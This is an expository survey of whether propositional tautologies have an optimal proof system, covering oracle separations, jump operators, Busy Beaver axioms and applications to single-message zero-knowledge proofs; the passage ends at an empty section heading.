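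In *The Proof Analysis Problem*, Arteche, Atserias and colleagues (2025) show that a polynomial-time algorithm can extract a satisfying assignment from any of the short resolution proofs. For extended Frege, they prove that deciding from such a proof whether φ is satisfiable is NP-complete. Atserias and Müller's method therefore probably does not carry over to extended Frege. The known proofs that extended Frege is not automatable rely on cryptographic assumptions, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP is enough. In *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege*, Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) find a similar obstacle for Frege systems whose formulas have only a fixed number of alternations between "and" and "or".

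Krajíček directly measures how hard it is to find a P-proof of a given tautology. The measure, i, is the smallest sum of a program's length in bits and the logarithm of its running time, taken over all programs that print such a proof. Every algorithm that finds P-proofs needs time at least proportional to 2^i on that tautology, and a version of Levin's search needs time at most 2^(ci) for some constant c. P is not automatable exactly when i can grow faster than the logarithm of the length of the shortest P-proof.

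His example uses a one-way permutation h, which rearranges the strings of each length and is easy to compute but hard to invert. Let B(x) be a bit that is easy to compute from x but hard to compute from h(x). For a string a with h(a) = b, the formula

if h(x) = b, then B(x) = B(a)

is a tautology, because a is the only string that h maps to b. A short proof writes down a and uses the fact that h never maps two strings to the same value. To find a proof given only b and the formula, however, one must in general do something as hard as computing the hidden bit. Otherwise one could try both possible values of the bit and see which formula has a proof.

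Gaevoy (2021) notes in *Simulations between proof systems* that nobody knows whether an optimal proof system, if one exists, could be automatable. Krajíček's formulas imply that it could not if one-way permutations exist. Some proof system accepts the string a as a proof of the formula above. An optimal system must simulate that system, so it also has polynomial-length proofs of all these formulas. If the optimal system were automatable, an algorithm could find those proofs in polynomial time and so compute the hidden bit from b. If one-way permutations exist, this is impossible, so an optimal system would have short proofs that no efficient algorithm can find.

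## Complexity classes and the evidence on whether an optimal system exists

Whether or not TAUT has an optimal proof system, the answer has consequences for complexity classes, and most of the evidence about which answer is right comes from these consequences.

### Equalities that would produce an optimal system

If NE = coNE, then an optimal proof system exists, and if E = NE, then a p-optimal one exists. These equalities correspond to NP = coNP and P = NP, but for time 2^O(n).

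By the 1989 theorem, an optimal system exists if one true theory has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent theory S with finitely many axioms. The number n has only about log n digits, so the pair (S, n) has length about |S| + log n. If Con_S(n) is false, a contradiction of length at most n certifies this, and n is exponential in log n. The pairs for which Con_S(n) is true therefore form a coNE set. If NE = coNE, these pairs have certificates as well, of length at most

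2^(c(|S| + log n)) = 2^(c|S|) · n^c

for some constant c. As in the earlier argument from NP = coNP, let T be S^1_2 with the true axiom that these certificates are reliable, so that T can prove Con_S(n) by checking one. For any fixed S the factor 2^(c|S|) is a constant, so the proof has length polynomial in n. If E = NE, an algorithm can decide within a similar time bound whether Con_S(n) is true, and the record of its run can serve as the certificate. An algorithm can then write the T-proofs in polynomial time, which gives a p-optimal system.

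In 2003 Johannes Köbler, Jochen Messner and Jacobo Torán weakened the two conditions to NEE = coNEE and EE = NEE. These classes allow double-exponential time, 2^(c·2^n). The argument above still works if we shorten the input by rounding n up to a power of two, 2^j, and writing only j in binary. For n = 1,000,000, j is 20, which takes five binary digits. The certificates now have length at most (2^j)^(c·2^|S|). The exponent grows rapidly with |S|, but the bound is still polynomial in n for any fixed S, which is all that optimality requires.

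With triple-exponential time, the same calculation gives only 2^((log n)^k), which is more than polynomial. For larger classes, Khaniki shows that if a nondeterministic class equals its complement at any fixed level of repeated exponentiation, then some proof system is optimal up to subexponential increases in length. He gets a fully optimal system at every level from the stronger assumption that an algorithm can convert each program for a set in the complementary class into a nondeterministic program for the same set.

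### What a proof of the conjecture would imply

If TAUT has no optimal system, then NE ≠ coNE, and even NEE ≠ coNEE. Either inequality implies NP ≠ coNP. To see this for NE, suppose NP = coNP and take any set L in coNE. We pad every string x with 2^|x| marks. Certificates of exponential length in |x| have polynomial length in the size of the padded string, so the padded version of L is in coNP and therefore in NP. Polynomial time in the padded length is exponential time in |x|, so L is in NE.

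A proof of the conjecture would thus establish more than P ≠ NP, so Pudlák expects it to be extremely difficult. For the same reason, the lack of a proof after more than 35 years is hardly evidence against the conjecture.

### Razborov's complete disjoint pair

A disjoint NP-pair is a pair of NP sets, C and D, with no member in common. The task is to tell which set a string belongs to, given that it belongs to one of them. In public-key cryptography, for example, C could contain the encryptions of the bit 0 and D those of the bit 1, with the random choices made during encryption as certificates. The sets are disjoint if no ciphertext decrypts to both bits.

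A pair (C, D) reduces to a pair (A, B) if a polynomial-time function maps C into A and D into B. A disjoint NP-pair is complete if every other one reduces to it. Alexander Razborov showed in 1994 that an optimal system for TAUT would produce a complete pair. For any proof system P, he considered these two sets, whose members consist of a formula F and a row of m marks:

- A_P contains (F, m) if F has a P-proof of length at most m.
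- B_P contains (F, m) if some assignment makes F false.

Both sets are in NP, and they are disjoint because P is sound. *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* explains that this "canonical pair" is complete if P is optimal. Let (C, D) be any disjoint NP-pair. For each string x, let F_x be a propositional formula that means "z is not a certificate that x belongs to D", where the bits of z are variables.

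1. If x belongs to D, a certificate for this gives an assignment that makes F_x false.
2. If x belongs to C, it does not belong to D, so F_x is a tautology. Let Q be a proof system that accepts all P-proofs and also accepts any certificate that x belongs to C as a proof of F_x. Q is sound because C and D are disjoint.
3. P simulates Q, so F_x has a P-proof of length at most m for every x in C, where m is a polynomial in |x|.

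The function that maps x to (F_x, m) therefore reduces (C, D) to the canonical pair of P. C and D only need to be disjoint, and no proof of this is required. Similarly, the 1989 theorem requires S to be consistent but does not require a proof of its consistency.

### Promise classes

Disjoint NP-pairs form a promise class, meaning that a program in the class must satisfy a promise that may be impossible to verify from its code. Here the promise is that no input has certificates for both sets. *Do There Exist Complete Sets for Promise Classes?* (Beyersdorff and Sadowski, 2010) uses proof systems to address this difficulty for promise classes in general. A candidate complete problem takes a program N and an input x, and runs N on x only after finding a short proof that N satisfies the promise on x. Without this check, the problem would violate the promise whenever N did. An optimal proof system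 has such short proofs for every program that satisfies its promise, provided the statements to be proved are in the set for which the system is optimal.

For disjoint NP-pairs, guessing the proof is enough. In the class UP, every member of a set must have exactly one certificate, and guessing would break this promise because different proofs would give different certificates. A p-optimal system avoids this problem because an algorithm can write one particular proof. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) and *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* list several results of this type.

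| If there are | then there is a complete problem for |
|---|---|
| an optimal system for TAUT | disjoint NP-pairs |
| a p-optimal system for TAUT | UP, and the class of sparse NP sets |
| a p-optimal system for SAT | TFNP, the search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are easy to check |
| p-optimal systems for both TAUT and SAT | NP ∩ coNP |
| p-optimal systems for true propositional formulas with two blocks of quantifiers | BPP, the sets that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time with random choices and a small probability of error |

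Beyersdorff and Sadowski also prove that TAUT has a p-optimal system if and only if every promise class whose promise can be expressed by tautologies has a complete problem. The "if" direction has a short proof because proof systems for TAUT form a promise class of functions, with soundness as the promise, and a complete function in this class is a p-optimal system.

There are reasons to doubt that such complete problems exist. Köbler, Messner and Torán proved that a promise class closed under reductions has a complete problem exactly when an algorithm can list programs that all keep the promise and together cover the whole class. Such a list is easy to make for NP, because any nondeterministic program with a polynomial time limit qualifies. A list for a promise class must exclude every program that breaks the promise and still include at least one for each problem in the class.

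Pudlák gives a more intuitive reason in the case of TFNP. Every problem in TFNP relies on some mathematical principle that guarantees a solution. For example, the pigeonhole principle guarantees that a function from N + 1 objects to N objects maps two of them to the same value, and the problem is to find two such objects. A complete problem would require a single principle that covers all such guarantees, and he thinks there is probably none. This argument concerns p-optimal systems for SAT, so it supports the conjecture about TAUT only by analogy. However, Dmitry Itsykson found a complete problem in 2009 for the promise class AvgBPP, the average-case version of BPP, so promise classes do not all lack complete problems.

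### A logic for polynomial time

A p-optimal system would also settle whether there is a logic whose sentences define exactly the properties of databases and graphs that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. Least fixed-point logic, which adds recursive definitions to first-order logic, does this for structures whose elements come in a fixed order. But the vertices of a graph have no natural order, and a sentence that refers to an order may be true of a graph under one order and false under another.

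The logic L≤ avoids this by counting a sentence as true in a structure of size n only if its truth does not depend on the order in any structure of size up to n. Checking this condition directly means comparing up to n! orders. Chen and Flum proved that L≤ is a logic for polynomial time, in which the truth of each fixed sentence can be tested in polynomial time, if and only if TAUT has a p-optimal system.

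The link is the almost optimal algorithm from the previous section. For any n, a propositional formula can express that a given sentence does not depend on the order up to size n. If the sentence never depends on the order, these formulas are all tautologies and form a set that is easy to recognise, so an almost optimal algorithm accepts them in polynomial time. If the sentence does depend on the order, it does so at some fixed size, and an exhaustive search finds this in constant time.

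### Sets that provably have or lack an optimal system

For some sets other than TAUT, the question has a definite answer. Every nonempty NP set has an optimal system whose proofs are the certificates. Certificates have polynomial length, so no other system's proofs can be more than polynomially shorter. Similarly, every nonempty set in P has a p-optimal system.

Messner proved in 1999 that no set that is hard for coNE has an optimal proof system, where "hard" means that every coNE set reduces to it in polynomial time. The set of valid sentences of first-order logic is hard for coNE because every decidable set reduces to it through the halting problem, so first-order logic has no optimal proof system. The question remains open for propositional logic.

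A diagonal argument, similar to the one for Stockmeyer's set Q₀, gives a coNE set L without an optimal system. Let f_1, f_2, ... be a list of all polynomial-time programs, where f_i takes about m^i steps on an input of length m. For each i and each n ≥ i², let x(i,n) be a string of length about n that encodes i and n. L contains x(i,n) unless f_i outputs x(i,n) on some input of length at most 2^√n.

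1. L is in coNE. If x(i,n) is not in L, the input on which f_i outputs it is a certificate, and the check takes about 2^(i√n) steps, which is at most 2^n.
2. Suppose f_i is a proof system for L. If x(i,n) had an f_i-proof of length at most 2^√n, then x(i,n) would not be in L, and f_i would be unsound. So every x(i,n) is in L, and its f_i-proofs are all longer than 2^√n.
3. Another proof system for L can accept each x(i,n) as a proof of itself. f_i does not simulate this system, so f_i is not optimal.

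Since i was arbitrary, L has no optimal system. The argument does not work for TAUT. A propositional formula stating that it has no proof of length s in f_i needs variables for all s bits of the possible proof, so the formula is longer than s, and a lower bound of s on the length of its proofs is useless. L avoids this problem because x(i,n) is exponentially shorter than the computations that decide whether it belongs to L.

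The result extends from L to all coNE-hard sets because if a set A has an optimal system P, so does any nonempty set B that reduces to A. If g is the reduction, a proof that x is in B can consist of x and a P-proof that g(x) is in A. This system is optimal because any short proof that x is in B is also a short proof that g(x) is in A, and P simulates it.

*Upward Translation of Optimal and P-Optimal Proof Systems in the Boolean Hierarchy* (Egidy, Glaßer and Herold, 2023) describes a search for a tipping point between NP, where all nonempty sets have optimal proof systems, and coNE, where some sets have none. TAUT lies between the two. The paper considers DP, the class of intersections of an NP set with a coNP set, and coDP, the class of unions of an NP set with a coNP set. If all sets in DP have p-optimal systems, then so do all sets in coDP.

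Nobody has found a set outside NP that has an optimal system, but such sets are known to exist under certain assumptions. Messner showed that if NP = coNP, there are arbitrarily complex sets with optimal systems. Yijia Chen, Jörg Flum and Moritz Müller showed that if NP is not negligibly small within E, in a certain technical sense, then some set in NE but outside NP has an optimal system.

### What oracles rule out

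An oracle is a subroutine that decides membership in some fixed set in a single step. Most known methods for comparing complexity classes, including simulation and diagonalisation, still work if all programs have access to the same oracle. Such methods therefore cannot prove a statement that is false relative to some oracle, even if the statement is true for ordinary computation. When there is an oracle, the formulas in TAUT may refer to its answers.

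Optimal proof systems exist relative to some oracles but not others. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed an oracle relative to which P = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of sets that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. Relative to this oracle, P = NP, and TAUT has a p-optimal system. For an oracle with the opposite result, Egidy and colleagues cite Krajíček and Pudlák's 1989 paper. These results show that the usual methods can neither prove nor refute the existence of optimal systems for coNP sets.

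Relative to one of Khaniki's oracles, no optimal proof system exists. For each program f, he reserves infinitely many lengths and considers formulas stating that the oracle contains no string of a given reserved length. Suppose f can have a short proof of one of these formulas. While checking it, f can query only a small fraction of the exponentially many strings that could be added to the oracle. Khaniki adds one that f does not query, which makes the formula false and f unsound. If f can never have such a short proof, he adds no strings of those lengths. The formulas are then true and easy to recognise, but f has no short proofs of them.

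Relative to this oracle, TAUT has no optimal system although every TFNP problem has a polynomial-time solution. Relative to another of Khaniki's oracles, E = NE, so TAUT has a p-optimal system, but there is no complete disjoint coNP-pair and hence no p-optimal system for SAT. The usual methods therefore cannot show that the conjecture about TAUT implies the conjecture that TFNP has no complete problem, or the reverse. *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* describes another oracle, relative to which P ≠ NP and all nonempty sets in NP and coNP have p-optimal systems, so proving the conjecture about TAUT from P ≠ NP alone would need new methods.

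Oracle results also limit attempts to weaken the condition NEE = coNEE further. Khaniki reports a result by Shai Ben-David and Anna Gringauze that for each class beyond double-exponential time, there is an oracle relative to which the nondeterministic version of the class equals its complement but TAUT has no optimal system.

Until recently, oracles concerned particular sets such as TAUT. Fabian Egidy and Christian Glaßer, in *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find*, were the first to rule out optimal systems for whole classes. One of their results concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP and coNP by allowing any fixed number of alternations between "there is a string" and "for all strings". Most researchers believe that it is infinite, meaning that additional alternations keep producing new sets. Egidy and Glaßer constructed two oracles:

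- Relative to the first, the polynomial hierarchy is infinite, and no set in PSPACE outside NP has an optimal system.
- Relative to the second, NP ≠ coNP, and no set whose members an algorithm can list has an optimal system, unless the set is decidable in nondeterministic time 2^((log n)^c) for some c.

For the first oracle, they consider each program f that remains a proof system for a set L however the oracle is extended. They try to hide short proofs of members of L in the oracle without giving f short proofs of the same members. If this works infinitely often, f is not optimal. If it fails, f gains a short proof whenever the oracle contains one. One can then guess the hidden proof and run f as if the oracle contained it. Since f proves only members of L under any extension of the oracle, this gives short certificates for the members of L, so L is in NP.

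Messner proved that arbitrarily complex sets have almost optimal algorithms, and he hoped to convert these algorithms into optimal proof systems for complex sets. Relative to the second oracle, arbitrarily complex sets still have almost optimal algorithms, but none of these sets outside the exempted class has an optimal proof system.

In February 2026 Egidy added two more oracles, using a method that keeps the oracle sparse, with only polynomially many strings up to each length. If the polynomial hierarchy is infinite without an oracle, it remains infinite relative to any sparse one, which makes it possible to combine separate constructions. Relative to one of the new oracles, the polynomial hierarchy is finite, but no set in PSPACE outside NP has an optimal system. Relative to the other, the polynomial hierarchy is infinite and every nonempty set in PSPACE has a p-optimal system. Together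 with the earlier results, this gives oracles for all four combinations of a finite or infinite hierarchy with the existence or absence of an optimal system. The usual methods therefore cannot derive either answer for TAUT from whether the hierarchy is finite or infinite. Egidy also has an oracle relative to which TAUT has no optimal system and no algorithm turns each proof system for TAUT into one that the original system cannot simulate.

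### How strong is the case for the conjecture?

Pudlák writes that researchers in proof complexity think TAUT probably has no p-optimal system. He relies on the intuition about promise classes and on the analogy with Gödel's theorem that led to CON^N, which expresses an equivalent of Krajíček and Pudlák's conjecture in terms of finite consistency statements. He acknowledges that there is no formal evidence for these conjectures and that belief in them depends on "subjective feelings".

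The case for P ≠ NP is stronger than the case against an optimal proof system in one respect. If P = NP, thousands of problems that have resisted every attempt at an efficient algorithm would all have one. An optimal proof system would have no comparable effect. Beyersdorff and Sadowski pointed out in 2010 that an optimal system was not known to imply any unlikely equality of complexity classes. The only known consequences were complete problems for promise classes. They thought it unclear which answer to expect. Egidy and Glaßer make a similar point about sets outside NP in general, and note that no widely believed assumption such as NP ≠ coNP is known to settle the question either way. They say researchers seem to lean towards a negative answer.

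If NE = coNE, then an optimal system exists. Most researchers believe that NE ≠ coNE, but this removes only one possible reason for an optimal system to exist, so it is not evidence against one. The oracle results do not favour either answer, since each holds relative to some oracle even when the polynomial hierarchy is infinite. The remaining support for the conjecture that TAUT has no optimal system comes from the analogy with Gödel's theorem and the doubt that a single list of programs could cover a whole promise class. These are good reasons to expect the conjecture to hold, but it is considerably less certain than P ≠ NP.

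## Constructing tautologies that a given checker finds hard

If no proof system is optimal, as conjectured, then for every proof system P there is another that P does not simulate. A proof of the conjecture might not show how to find this other system, since it could derive a contradiction from the assumption that P is optimal. It is a separate question whether an algorithm can take the program for any proof system P and write the program for one that P does not simulate.

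### Jump operators

A jump operator for TAUT is a function J that maps the program for any proof system P to the program for a proof system J(P) that P does not simulate. J is recursive if an algorithm computes it. If the input is not a proof system, J may return anything. This exemption matters because no algorithm can decide whether a given program is sound.

If an optimal system exists, there is no jump operator, because the optimal system simulates every system. If none exists, we can choose for each P some system that P does not simulate. These choices form a jump operator, but perhaps no algorithm computes it. A jump operator therefore exists if and only if the conjecture that there is no optimal system is true. The existence of a recursive jump operator implies the conjecture and might be a stronger claim.

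A recursive jump operator J could be applied repeatedly to a proof system P to generate P, J(P), J(J(P)) and so on. A single system can combine all of these if each proof specifies which member of the sequence it uses and includes enough padding to keep the checking time polynomial in the proof's length. This combined system would still not be optimal, because J would map it to a stronger one.

### Candidates from consistency axioms

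Krajíček and Pudlák proposed the first candidates in 1989, though Egidy notes that one is already implicit in Buss's earlier work. For a system of the form P(T), the natural candidate is P(T′), where T′ is T with the added axiom "T is consistent". An arbitrary proof system P does not come with a theory, so we use S(P), which is S^1_2 with the soundness statement for P as an added axiom. Taking T to be S(P) gives the candidate J(P) = P(S(P)′). An algorithm can compute the program for J(P) from the program for P.

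The finite consistency statements of T serve as test formulas, which should be easy for J(P) and hard for P.

1. T has finitely many axioms and is sequential, so by Pudlák's upper bound it has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). J(P) therefore has polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding tautologies τ_T(n).
2. Suppose P simulates J(P). Then P also has polynomial-length proofs of these tautologies, and S(P), which assumes that P is sound, has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n).
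3. T proves that S(P) is consistent, so CON^N+ rules this out.

J is therefore a recursive jump operator if CON^N+ is true.

One could also leave out the extra consistency axiom and use the finite consistency of S(P) itself to test P. The argument above then fails at step 3, because S(P) has polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency. The formulas may still be hard for P. If P is extended Frege, S(P) has the same theorems as S^1_2, and these formulas might confirm Krajíček and Pudlák's suspicion that P(S^1_2) is strictly stronger than extended Frege.

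Krajíček (2026), in *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs*, notes that none of the known candidates has been proved to work, even assuming that hard formulas for P exist. CON^N implies that there is some theory whose finite consistency S(P) cannot prove in polynomial length, but that theory need not be the one obtained by adding a consistency axiom. The choice of axiom matters because, by Hrubeš's theorem, some true axioms that a strong theory cannot prove do not help here.

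### From stronger systems to hard formulas

A hard sequence for a proof system P is a sequence of tautologies ψ_1, ψ_2, ... such that an algorithm can write ψ_n in time polynomial in n, but no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest P-proof of ψ_n. A hard sequence gives a stronger system, which accepts all P-proofs and also accepts a row of n marks as a proof of ψ_n.

For the converse, *Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) uses a convenient version of the argument. It builds from P a system P* in which a proof of a formula φ consists of a circuit C, a P-proof that C outputs only tautologies, and an input w such that C(w) = φ. Now let Q be a system that P* does not simulate, and let C_n be a circuit that runs Q on proofs of length up to n. If P had polynomial-length proofs that each C_n outputs only tautologies, these proofs would let P* simulate Q. The formulas stating that each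 C_n outputs only tautologies are therefore a hard sequence for P. A jump operator that finds Q from P* is enough to compute them.

Khaniki proved in 2024 that recursive jump operators exist exactly when some algorithm can take the program for any proof system and compute a sequence of tautologies that is hard for that system. Egidy reports that the equivalence also holds if the algorithm must run in polynomial time, or if it may fail to halt on programs that are not proof systems.

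The running time of the algorithm doesn't matter because the new proof system can do the slow computation itself. Suppose computing J(P) takes a very long time. Let J′(P) be a program whose input is a string w and a row of t marks. It spends up to t steps computing J(P) and, if it finishes, up to t steps running J(P) on w. If it runs out of steps, it runs P on w instead. This program is easy to write because it only has to contain the programs for J and P. For a fixed P, computing J(P) takes a fixed number of steps. Even if that number is 10^100, it adds only a constant to the length of each proof. J′(P) therefore simulates J(P), so P does not simulate J′(P).

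Khaniki also proposed a new candidate based on interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks a prover random questions and becomes convinced with high probability. As with the other candidates, nobody has shown that it works.

### A program that runs the system meant to beat it

Khaniki asked whether TAUT must have a recursive jump operator if it has no optimal proof system. In June 2026 Egidy showed that the usual methods cannot prove that it must. He constructed an oracle relative to which the polynomial hierarchy is infinite, TAUT has no optimal proof system, and TAUT has no recursive jump operator.

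The construction must rule out every algorithm J that might be a jump operator. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own code, so some program W computes J(W) and runs the resulting system on its input. If W is a proof system, J is not a jump operator, because W trivially simulates J(W).

Without an oracle, this does not refute J, because W may not be a proof system. Let J be the candidate that adds a consistency axiom, so that J(W) is P(T) for a theory T with the axiom "W is sound". W accepts the same proofs as P(T), and T can prove this. T therefore proves that P(T) is sound, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Since T is inconsistent, P(T) proves every formula, and so does W. This means W is not a proof system, and a jump operator may return anything for such a program.

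Egidy uses the oracle to prevent this. His version of W first computes J(W) and then looks for a permit in the oracle. It runs the system J(W) on its input only if it finds one, and otherwise uses a fixed, ordinary proof system. There are three main cases:

- If J never halts on W, then J is not a recursive jump operator, because it must return something for every program.
- If J(W) can be made unsound, the oracle makes it so and contains no permit. W is then an ordinary proof system, but J(W) is not a proof system at all.
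- If J(W) is a proof system, the oracle contains a permit. W is then also a proof system, and it simulates J(W).

J can consult the oracle too, so the permit must not change J's answer. Egidy therefore hides the permit among strings too long for J to query while computing J(W). Later additions to the oracle may make J(W) unsound, so a second kind of string can revoke a permit. The construction also excludes an optimal system by ensuring that there is no complete disjoint NP-pair.

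In ordinary computation, the permit can only be stored in W itself, which would change W into a different program, for which J might have a different output. So the oracle is not evidence against the consistency candidates, and TAUT may well have a recursive jump operator. Answering Khaniki's question negatively without an oracle would involve proving that TAUT has no optimal system, and therefore that NP ≠ coNP.

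Egidy found that the stronger system is computable for the sets already known to have no optimal system. For example, if f_i is a proof system for the diagonal set L from the previous section, all the strings x(i,n) belong to L and have only long f_i-proofs, so a jump operator can extend f_i to accept each of them as a proof of itself. Egidy also proves that if a nonempty set A has a recursive jump operator and reduces to B, then B has one. Every set that is hard for coNE therefore has a recursive jump operator, and a recursive jump operator for any nonempty coNP set would give one for TAUT.

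### Axioms that state Busy Beaver values

The consistency candidates use a different axiom for every proof system. The preprint *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) replaces them with a single list of axioms. The Busy Beaver value BB(k) is the largest number of steps a k-state Turing machine can take on a blank tape before halting. For machines with two symbols, BB(2) is 6 and BB(5) is 47,176,870. No algorithm computes BB(k) for every k. If one did, we could decide whether a given k-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(k) steps.

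For each k, let B_k be S^1_2 plus an axiom that 2^x exists for every number x and an axiom giving the exact value of BB(k). Monroe's theorem is that TAUT has no optimal proof system if and only if, for every true theory S that contains S^1_2 and all sufficiently large k (depending on S), no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs of Con_{B_k}(n).

The axioms are strong because a Busy Beaver value settles consistency questions. For any consistent theory T and large enough k, some k-state machine searches all T-proofs and halts only if it finds a contradiction. The exponentiation axiom lets B_k prove that the search would reach any given contradiction, even if exponentially many other candidates came first. B_k can also verify that the machine has not halted after BB(k) steps and conclude that it never will, so B_k proves that T is consistent. This verification may be extremely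 long, but its length does not depend on n.

Suppose there is no optimal system. By the Krajíček–Pudlák theorem, for every true S there is a consistent T whose finite consistency S cannot prove in polynomial length. For large k, B_k proves that T is consistent, so any contradiction in T would give one in B_k that is only polynomially longer. If S had short proofs of the finite consistency of B_k, it would therefore also have short proofs for T, which it does not. Conversely, if an optimal system P exists, S(P) has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{B_k}(n) for every k.

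The conjecture thus implies that, for every proof system P, the sequence of tautologies expressing the finite consistency of B_k is hard for P whenever k is sufficiently large. These tautologies are easy to write once k and BB(k) are fixed. But this does not give a recursive jump operator, because no algorithm computes BB(k), and the theorem gives no way to compute how large k must be for a given P.

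Monroe also proves, without assuming the conjecture, that a fixed true theory can certify only finitely many exceptions. Let S be a true theory, and let A be a true theory that can reason about exponentiation and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. Then A can prove for only finitely many k that S has proofs of all the finite consistency statements for S^1_2 together with the value of BB(k). Otherwise one could search the theorems of A for correct upper bounds on BB(k) for arbitrarily large k, and so decide the halting problem. This limits what A can prove about the existence of the S-proofs, but it doesn't show that they are long or that they don't exist.

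### Hard formulas chosen at random

Since nobody can compute the Busy Beaver axioms, one might try choosing an axiom at random. Call a string random if every program that prints it is nearly as long as the string itself. Almost all long strings are random, but Gregory Chaitin proved that any fixed true theory can prove this for only finitely many of them. Let S be a true sequential theory with finitely many axioms. Monroe conjectures that if x is a sufficiently long random string, the finite consistency of S with the axiom "x is random" has only exponentially long S-proofs. If this is correct, choosing a long string by coin tosses would almost always produce a hard sequence for S, though one could not prove in S that the choice had succeeded. Hrubeš's theorem refutes Monroe's earlier, more general conjecture linking relative consistency to short proofs.

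Proof complexity generators are a more established source of random candidates. In *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators*, Krajíček (2022) writes that there are essentially two classes of formulas that might plausibly be hard for strong proof systems: soundness statements and formulas built from generators. A generator is an easily computed function g that maps n-bit strings to longer ones, such as strings of n + 1 bits. There are twice as many strings of n + 1 bits as of n bits, so at least half of the longer strings are not values of g. For any such string b, the formula expressing "g(x) ≠ b for every x" is a tautology.

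Krajíček conjectures that some generator g is hard for all proof systems. For each system and each polynomial bound, all but finitely many of the formulas from g would then need proofs longer than the bound. Equivalently, every infinite NP set contains a value of g. If an infinite NP set contained none, a certificate that b belongs to the set would also be a short proof that b is not a value of g.

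A single sequence of hard formulas cannot defeat every proof system, because some system accepts all the formulas in that sequence as axioms. A generator can avoid this problem only if no polynomial-time algorithm finds a string b outside its range for every n. So such a generator, if one exists, does not provide a recursive jump operator, and an optimal system might still exist. Like every other system, it would need long proofs for the generator's formulas.

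### Zero-knowledge proofs in a single message

Hard sequences are also useful in cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it could show that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution without giving away any of the solution. In general, the statement is that some formula φ is satisfiable, and the prover has a satisfying assignment w. "Reveals nothing else" means there is a simulator, an efficient algorithm that is not given w but produces messages that no efficient test can distinguish from the prover's.

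In 1994 Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren showed that zero-knowledge proofs cannot consist of a single message or exclude false statements with certainty. Suppose a single message were enough and the verifier never accepted a false statement. Then one could easily decide whether a formula φ is satisfiable by running the simulator on φ and giving its output to the verifier, which would accept exactly when φ is satisfiable.

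Ilango avoids this obstacle by weakening the definition to require only that a chosen theory, such as set theory, has no short proof that no simulator exists. His construction uses witness-indistinguishable proofs, each of which is a single message. They never prove a false statement, and if φ has two satisfying assignments, no efficient test can tell which one the prover used. This second property guarantees nothing if φ has only one satisfying assignment. Such proofs exist under several standard cryptographic assumptions.

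Let ψ_1, ψ_2, ... be a hard sequence for the proof system based on the chosen theory. The users agree on a number n, which sets the level of security. Using w, the prover writes a witness-indistinguishable proof that

φ ∨ ¬ψ_n is satisfiable,

and the verifier checks it. Because ψ_n is a tautology, no assignment satisfies ¬ψ_n. The proof therefore establishes that φ is satisfiable, and the verifier never accepts a false statement.

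If some assignment v satisfied ¬ψ_n, anyone who had v could write such proofs without knowing w, and no efficient test could distinguish them from the prover's, so v would give a simulator. A proof that no simulator exists would therefore also show that v does not exist and that ψ_n is a tautology. Since ψ_n has no short proof, the claim that no simulator exists has no short proof either. To make this precise, Ilango chooses ψ_n to be hard even for a stronger system that assumes the witness-indistinguishable proofs are secure.

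This rules out actual attacks. Suppose the theory proves that every prover with a simulator resists a certain kind of attack, but an efficient attack of that kind succeeds against Ilango's prover.

1. A calculation of polynomial length can estimate how often the attack succeeds, and the theory can verify it. Ilango assumes here that P = BPP, so that this calculation does not need random choices.
2. The theory then has a short proof that the prover has no simulator.
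3. By the previous argument, there is a short proof that ψ_n is a tautology, which contradicts the choice of ψ_n.

The argument covers every falsifiable security property, meaning one that can be tested by running an attack. One example is that the message does not help anyone find a satisfying assignment for φ. In 2020 Benjamin Kuykendall and Mark Zhandry had already used the same combined formula for this purpose, assuming little more than NP ≠ coNP. That assumption guarantees that suitable formulas exist but gives no way to compute them, whereas an algorithm can generate a sequence of them if, as conjectured, no optimal proof system exists.

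A single-message proof cannot have every property of zero-knowledge proofs. For example, it cannot prevent a recipient from passing the message on and convincing others that φ is satisfiable. For this reason, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no single prover has every falsifiable property. Ilango's prover depends on the property that the users want and the axioms they need to derive it from the existence of a simulator.

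### The version of the conjecture that Ilango needs

If no proof system is optimal, then ψ_n lacks a short proof for infinitely many n, but it may have one for other n. This is too weak for cryptography, because the users might choose one of those other n. Ilango therefore assumes that no system is optimal even infinitely often, meaning that no system can match each rival at infinitely many proof lengths. Every proof system then has a hard sequence whose formulas lack short proofs for all but finitely many n. He considers this assumption as plausible as the original conjecture.

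Ilango calls both of his main assumptions necessary. For witness-indistinguishable proofs, this follows immediately. Witness indistinguishability is a falsifiable property that every zero-knowledge proof has, so any method that achieves all the falsifiable properties of zero-knowledge proofs must produce witness-indistinguishable proofs.

The argument for the other assumption uses commitments, which fix a bit without revealing it. Suppose the prover shows that a commitment contains 1, and the receiver tries to turn the prover's message into a proof of this fact in some fixed, sound system R. If the prover had a simulator, the receiver could not succeed. Otherwise, one could run the simulator and then the receiver's method on any commitment to tell whether it contains 1. Resistance to this attack is therefore a falsifiable property of zero-knowledge proofs.

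Suppose an optimal system exists. For any verifier that never accepts a false statement, some tautologies express that the verifier accepts no message up to a given length for an envelope containing 0. An algorithm can write these tautologies, so they have short proofs in the optimal system. Let R accept a verifier's program, a message it accepts, and the corresponding proof in the optimal system. The receiver can then always succeed, whichever prover sent the message. An infinitely often optimal system gives the same result at infinitely many security levels, which is enough to break the property. This argument, which also assumes that certain one-way functions exist, shows that the conjecture is needed for obtaining every falsifiable property, but Ilango notes that the properties of practical interest might not require it.

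### What the verifier has to take on trust

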